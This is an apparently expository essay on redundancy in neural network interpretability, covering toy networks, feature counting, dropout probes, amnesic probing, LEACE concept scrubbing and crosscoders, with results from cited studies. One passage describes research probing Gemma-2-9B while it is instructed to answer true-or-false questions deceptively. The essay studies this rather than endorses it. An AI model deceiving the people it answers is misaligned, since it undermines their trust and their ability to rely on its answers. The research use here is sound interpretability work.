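Removing A's signal lowers λ from 1 to 0, so the output falls by 1 + γ. If B is a pure counterweight, own is 0 and the intact output is also 1 + γ, so the removal reduces the output to 0, as in the toy counterweight network. The fall is smaller than A's direct effect, but it equals the combined contribution of A and B. Opposition alone can keep the output from falling only when γ = −1, and then A's signal has no lasting effect on the output in the intact network either.

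If all compensation were opposition that existed before the removal, the removal rule would mostly work. It would measure a variable's net effect correctly, although a threshold could still exclude small effects. A researcher would count A as carrying the variable and B as limiting its influence, and would be wrong to interpret the rise in B's contribution after A's removal as evidence of a second copy of the variable.

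The backup network has γ = −1 and own = 1, so its output is 1 at every dose from 1 to −1. Changing A alone will never change the output, however carefully an experimenter controls the dose, so the lack of an effect in this case isn't due to a flaw in the intervention.

GPT-2 small's name movers fall between these cases. Part of the compensation comes from heads that suppress the name less, and part from backup heads with their own route to the name. Measuring each responding component at dose 0 would help separate these two sources, but it requires knowing which components respond and using a dose that removes everything they respond to. The midpoint between two names may not remove all of it.

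## When the same information is computed in several places: one feature or many

In GPT-2 small, the three name movers and several backup heads each copy the right name from the text to the output. Removing one head tests a whole feature if each head is a feature, but only part of one if the name is the feature, which would explain why the model still answers correctly.

There are at least three ways to count features in such a case:

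- By site, every component that carries the information is a separate feature.
- By variable, all the components that carry the same information are one feature.
- By mechanism, components are separate features only if they compute the information in different ways.

The table counts the features in each intact example network, for inputs of 0 and 1.

| Network | By site | By variable | By mechanism |
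|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Either-or | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterweight | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the either-or network, A and B both copy u, so it has two sites but only one variable and one mechanism. In the intact backup network, B is always 0 and carries no information. If we also count what B does after A is removed, that network has two sites and two mechanisms, because A copies u while B computes what is missing. In the counterweight network, one could read u from either component, but B gets it by scaling A.

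If we count features by variable, a removal experiment has to remove the variable everywhere it appears. In the either-or network, that means removing u from A and B together, which lowers the output from 1 to 0. The same joint removal lowers the output to 0 in the other three networks, so u would count as used in all four under the removal rule. However, the experiment no longer distinguishes what A does from what B does.

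Two mechanisms can also produce the same variable on every possible input. Suppose a network decides whether the sum of two numbers is even. One component could add the numbers and check the last digit, while another checks whether the numbers are both even or both odd. Both always give the same answer, so they count as one feature if features are defined by the variable computed, but as two if they are defined by mechanism. An experimenter could tell them apart by overwriting the sum inside the network, which would affect only the component that uses it.

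### Inputs on which the copies disagree

A more realistic case is Mueller's imagined pair of neurons, one for geographical terms and one for political terms, which both help to predict country names. Suppose they respond as follows:

| Prompt | Geography neuron | Politics neuron |
|---|---|---|
| "Nairobi is the capital of" | 1 | 1 |
| "Twelve plus five is" | 0 | 0 |
| "The river Tagus rises in" | 1 | 0 |
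| "The first woman to win a presidential election came from" | 0 | 1 |

On a dataset of capitals and arithmetic, the two neurons always agree, so a researcher counting variables would find one feature. Adding rivers and elections raises that count to two, and removing the geography neuron should damage the answer about the Tagus. Counting sites gives two features on both datasets. Counting mechanisms also gives two, because the neurons respond to different words, but a researcher could not tell this from the activations on the first dataset.

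The example suggests varying the inputs to test whether the supposed copies ever disagree, in line with Mueller's advice to use more varied prompts. One clear disagreement shows that two components carry different variables. Agreement is weaker evidence, because it covers only the inputs the researcher tried. In the either-or network, A and B would agree on every input.

A researcher should compare the components' effects on the output as well as when they are active. Munigety tested the name features in GPT-2 small on new names, new content words and reworded prompts, and found that the features' effects on the output could weaken substantially even when their activity did not. Two components could therefore respond alike to every input and still have different effects.

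### Probes that find only one copy

Redundancy can also occur inside a single activation vector, where it misleads experimenters who use a probe to decide what to change. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vector that contains two identical copies of a sentence's grammatical structure. A probe may learn to use only the second copy while the model's later layers use only the first. If the experimenter edits the vector until the probe predicts a different structure, only the second copy changes, and the model's output stays the same.

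They hide a random share of the vector from the probe at each training step so that the probe doesn't depend on one copy. This dropout is applied to the probe, not to the model. An edit guided by the probe should then change both copies.

Tucker and colleagues first looked for redundancy in BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. They split each of its 768-number vectors in half and estimated how much information, in nats, each half contained about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree.

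| Version of BERT | First half | Second half | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Trained further to answer questions | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 |

If the halves held separate information, the whole would contain at least their sum. It contains hardly more than the second half alone, so the halves must overlap. The model could still store the structure only once, because a single direction in activation space usually involves neurons in both halves, and a variable stored along that direction could produce the same result. Whether the information counts as redundant depends on whether the sites are neurons or directions.

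The main experiment used ambiguous sentences such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Tucker and colleagues edited BERT's vectors towards each grammatical reading in turn and compared the answers. Earlier work with ordinary probes had found no evidence that the question-answering model used grammatical structure. Tucker and colleagues also found small or noisy effects with ordinary probes, but much larger ones when they hid 40% of the vector during the probe's training (dropout). With probes for word depth, every nonzero dropout rate gave a larger effect than no dropout on all three sets of sentences (about 700 prompts in total).

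Dropout made the probes slightly worse at recovering the grammar, so better probes don't explain the difference. The dropout probes may have produced larger edits, which would tend to have larger effects whatever they contained. But the answers moved in the direction each reading predicts, and edits towards the correct reading improved the model's answers on a separate set of 288 questions. This is good evidence that the model uses grammatical structure and that ordinary probes had missed this. The result doesn't show which copy the model uses, because the edit is meant to change all of them.

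The models that judge whether one sentence follows from another showed no effect above 1 percentage point with any probe. Tucker and colleagues suggest these models may not use grammatical structure. But the models gave the same answer every time on the ambiguous sentences, and one of them was already 99% accurate on a second test, so neither test was a good way to detect an effect.

### Removing a concept from all its linear copies

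If a variable may have several copies, one can try to remove all of them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this by repeating three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Delete the directions that the classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and stop once it does little better than always guessing the most common class.

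Suppose the activations are (u, u, n), where n is unrelated to u. If the first classifier uses only the first number, deleting that number leaves (0, u, n), and the second classifier can use the other copy. A second round of deletion leaves (0, 0, n), from which no linear classifier can recover u.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's final vectors and measured how often the model still predicted the right word, with that word visible in the input. Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Removing information about where phrases begin and end left accuracy at 94%, even though probes could read that information with 83–85% accuracy. The researchers suggested that an earlier part of the model might already have used it.

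The weakness of this method is that it deletes much more than its target. Removing grammatical relations, such as subject and object, meant deleting 738 of the 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and compared the original method with two that delete only one direction per class. The table gives word-prediction accuracy after each removal, with the accuracy after deleting an equal number of random directions in brackets. The intact model scored 94.1%.

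| Property removed | Repeated classifiers | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With repeated classifiers, random deletion did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are not evidence that the model uses those two properties. With the newer methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random deletion, though it did much less damage than the original experiments had suggested.

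*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. The newer methods can therefore remove all the copies at once by removing the differences between the averages. Equal averages are enough because, for the usual (convex) measures of error, a linear classifier's average error on a class is at least its error at that class's average. If all the averages coincide, the classifier can do no better than a constant. In the example (u, u, n), the averages for u = 0 and u = 1 differ along (1, 1, 0), and deleting that one direction removes both copies.

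LEACE makes the smallest change that equalises the averages. If μ is the overall average, the formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that varies with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

### Copies that reappear in later layers

Removing every linear copy at one layer doesn't keep the information out of later layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, the accuracy of probes in later layers fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. One likely source is the word itself, since a later layer could work out from "dog" that it is a noun. When they hid the word and removed the part-of-speech information at the second layer, later probes were only 33–42% accurate, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class.

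Belrose and colleagues therefore remove the concept from every layer in order, fitting each removal after applying the earlier ones. The backup network shows why the order matters. Suppose inputs of 0 and 1 are equally common. B is always 0 in the intact network, so a removal fitted to that network deletes nothing from B. Removing u from A sets A to its average of 0.5, and B then becomes 0.5 when u = 1 and stays at 0 when u = 0. The output is now 1 when u = 1 and 0.5 when u = 0, so it still depends on u. A removal fitted to B after this change sets B to its new average of 0.25, and the output is 0.75 for both inputs.

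They used this procedure, which they call concept scrubbing, to remove information about parts of speech from seven language models. The table gives the prediction error for four of them, in bits per byte of text. The last column gives the error of a model that predicts using only how common each token is.

| Model | Intact | Random removal | Concept scrubbing | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
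| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA, 30 billion | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on parts of speech. The comparison with random removal supports this, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models made worse predictions than token frequencies alone would give, which suggests that scrubbing distorted the input to later layers as well as removing information from it. Another method that also removes all linear information raised the error of the smallest LLaMA model to 3.24, nearly twice the error with LEACE.

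Removing all linear information about a concept still leaves its nonlinear forms intact. Suppose nouns produce the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, and verbs produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) equally often. Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, but the product of the two numbers is 1 for every noun and −1 for every verb. The example also shows a problem studied in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), where a method removes linear information overall but not within each category of a task. If the second number stands for the category, the first number perfectly separates nouns from verbs within either category. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can remove every nonlinear form without destroying other information.

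If scrubbing has no effect, this therefore shows at most that the model can perform the task without the linear form of the concept on the inputs tested. If removal does cause damage, the deleted directions may have carried something correlated with the concept, such as a word's position in the sentence. To check for this, both Elazar and colleagues and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its last step. In the 2025 study, accuracy rose to about 97% with either newer method, compared with 94% for the intact model. The labels must therefore have provided help that the model didn't originally have, so the recovery can't prove that only the concept was missing.

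### Features that a probe reads and features that change the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe that reads whether a statement is true. They studied Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while it followed an instruction to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 candidate features, then ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how much a small change in each affected the answer. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

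Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer on 13% of statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed it on 6%, and removing random features changed it on 1%. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared ones.

Part of this gap comes from how Tiwari and colleagues chose the features, since the shared ones had to influence the answer individually to make the second list. When they chose features on half the data and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. They also chose the probe's list without considering how active each feature was, and removing an inactive feature can't change anything. When they took activity into account, removing 16 features chosen using the probe changed 17.6% of answers.

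Redundancy could explain some of the remaining difference, and removing the probe's features after the shared ones would test this. The study shows that a feature's alignment with a probe poorly predicts its separate effect, but the model may still use the features with small effects.

### Dictionaries that span layers

A sparse autoencoder covers one place in a network, so a variable that persists through ten layers can appear as ten features. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for many layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. If aₗ is the activation vector at layer l, the crosscoder computes the features f and reconstructs each layer from them:

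f = ReLU(Σ Eₗaₗ + b)

âₗ = Dₗf + bₗ

The sum runs over the layers, and ReLU sets negative values to 0. Training adjusts the matrices Eₗ and Dₗ and the constants b and bₗ, and penalises having many active features, which favours merging repeated ones. In a hypothetical example with three variables that persist across layers, separate autoencoders would find 13 features and an ideal crosscoder would find three.

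A crosscoder counts features by variable, treating features at different layers as the same if they are active on the same inputs, even if they point in different directions. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder described the activations better than separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, so many features were repeated across layers. The crosscoder needed about twice as much computation to train to the same quality.

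Crosscoders may merge less than they seem to. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained them on eight layers of four language models. Each feature's output weights were spread almost evenly over the layers, as one would expect of a merged feature. The researchers then blanked out one layer of the crosscoder's input at a time and measured the average relative change in each feature's activation, Sₗ. Their score is

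coherence = Σ Sₗ / (largest Sₗ)

The measure of how many layers a feature depends on is 1 if it depends on one layer and 8 if it depends equally on all eight. The average was only about 2. Removing one layer at a time is reasonable here because a crosscoder adds up its inputs, as in the sum network. Like an ordinary probe, the crosscoder apparently read the information from one or two layers and did not use it in the others.

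Demou and colleagues used much the same remedy as Tucker and colleagues, hiding random layers during training. They also made the weights for different layers share a common structure. Together, the two changes roughly doubled the coherence score, and a language model judged 3 to 13 times as many features to be meaningful concepts. But the shared structure alone gave better features for six classification tasks than the combination. Hiding layers also favors features that draw on many layers, so a high coherence score doesn't show that the model itself uses the variable in all of them.

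The cross-layer transcoder is a related tool for describing what MLP layers compute. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026) credits the method to Anthropic researchers. Researchers use it to draw graphs of how features influence one another and the output. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that the transcoder replaces several copies of a signal in such a graph with a single node.

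The danger is that two different computations can be active on the same inputs. Suppose the MLPs in layers 1 and 5 both write u. In one network, layer 5 reads u from layer 1 and repeats it. In another, layer 5 computes u again from the original text. The activations could be identical on every ordinary input, in which case a dictionary that spans layers would describe both networks in the same way. But removing layer 1's output would eliminate both copies of u in the first network and only layer 1's copy in the second.

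Lindsey and colleagues warned that the causal description from a merged dictionary probably differs from what the model does. In the toy backup network, B is never active in normal runs, so a dictionary trained on those runs would predict that removing A lowers the output to 0, when the output actually stays at 1. In the counterweight network, A and B would become one feature that writes 1 in A's layer and −0.7 in B's. The net effect of 0.3 is correct, but the graph would no longer contain B as a separate component that responds to A.

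Current dictionaries also leave much unexplained. In the best of four designs tested in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), about 62% of the influence on a prediction passed through features, by one measure. The rest passed through error terms, which make up for inexact reconstruction. Graphs built from these dictionaries also usually hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't show attention moving to another copy of the information after one copy is removed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes how to reliably detect when such explanations misdescribe the model as a question that is still open.

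Merging doesn't solve the original problem with removal either. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that removing most cross-layer features one at a time had no effect. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper attributes this to redundancy. Some of the features with no effect may have been irrelevant to the prediction, but the result is a reason not to assume that each merged feature is the only one carrying its variable.

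### Matching the count to the purpose

Counting features by site suits pruning and editing, because engineers delete or change particular components. But the count depends on how one divides the network. Splitting a layer into neurons instead of directions can turn one feature into hundreds, each with too small an effect to pass a threshold.

Counting by variable, which treats all copies of the same information as one feature, is better for finding out whether a model depends on that information at all, or for removing it. Deleting one copy of a dangerous fact achieves little if the model can read another. The drawback is that whether two copies carry the same information depends on the dataset. Someone who merged Mueller's two neurons after looking only at capitals would damage answers about elections when trying to remove geography.

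Counting by mechanism is most useful for predicting errors on new inputs. If two components compute a variable in the same way, an unusual input that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in the other, so the second copy offers little protection. Copies with different mechanisms are less likely to fail together. But counting this way requires working out how each component computes its result and deciding how different two methods must be to count as separate mechanisms. The backup heads in GPT-2 small, for example, differ in which names they attend to, and could reasonably be counted as one mechanism or several.
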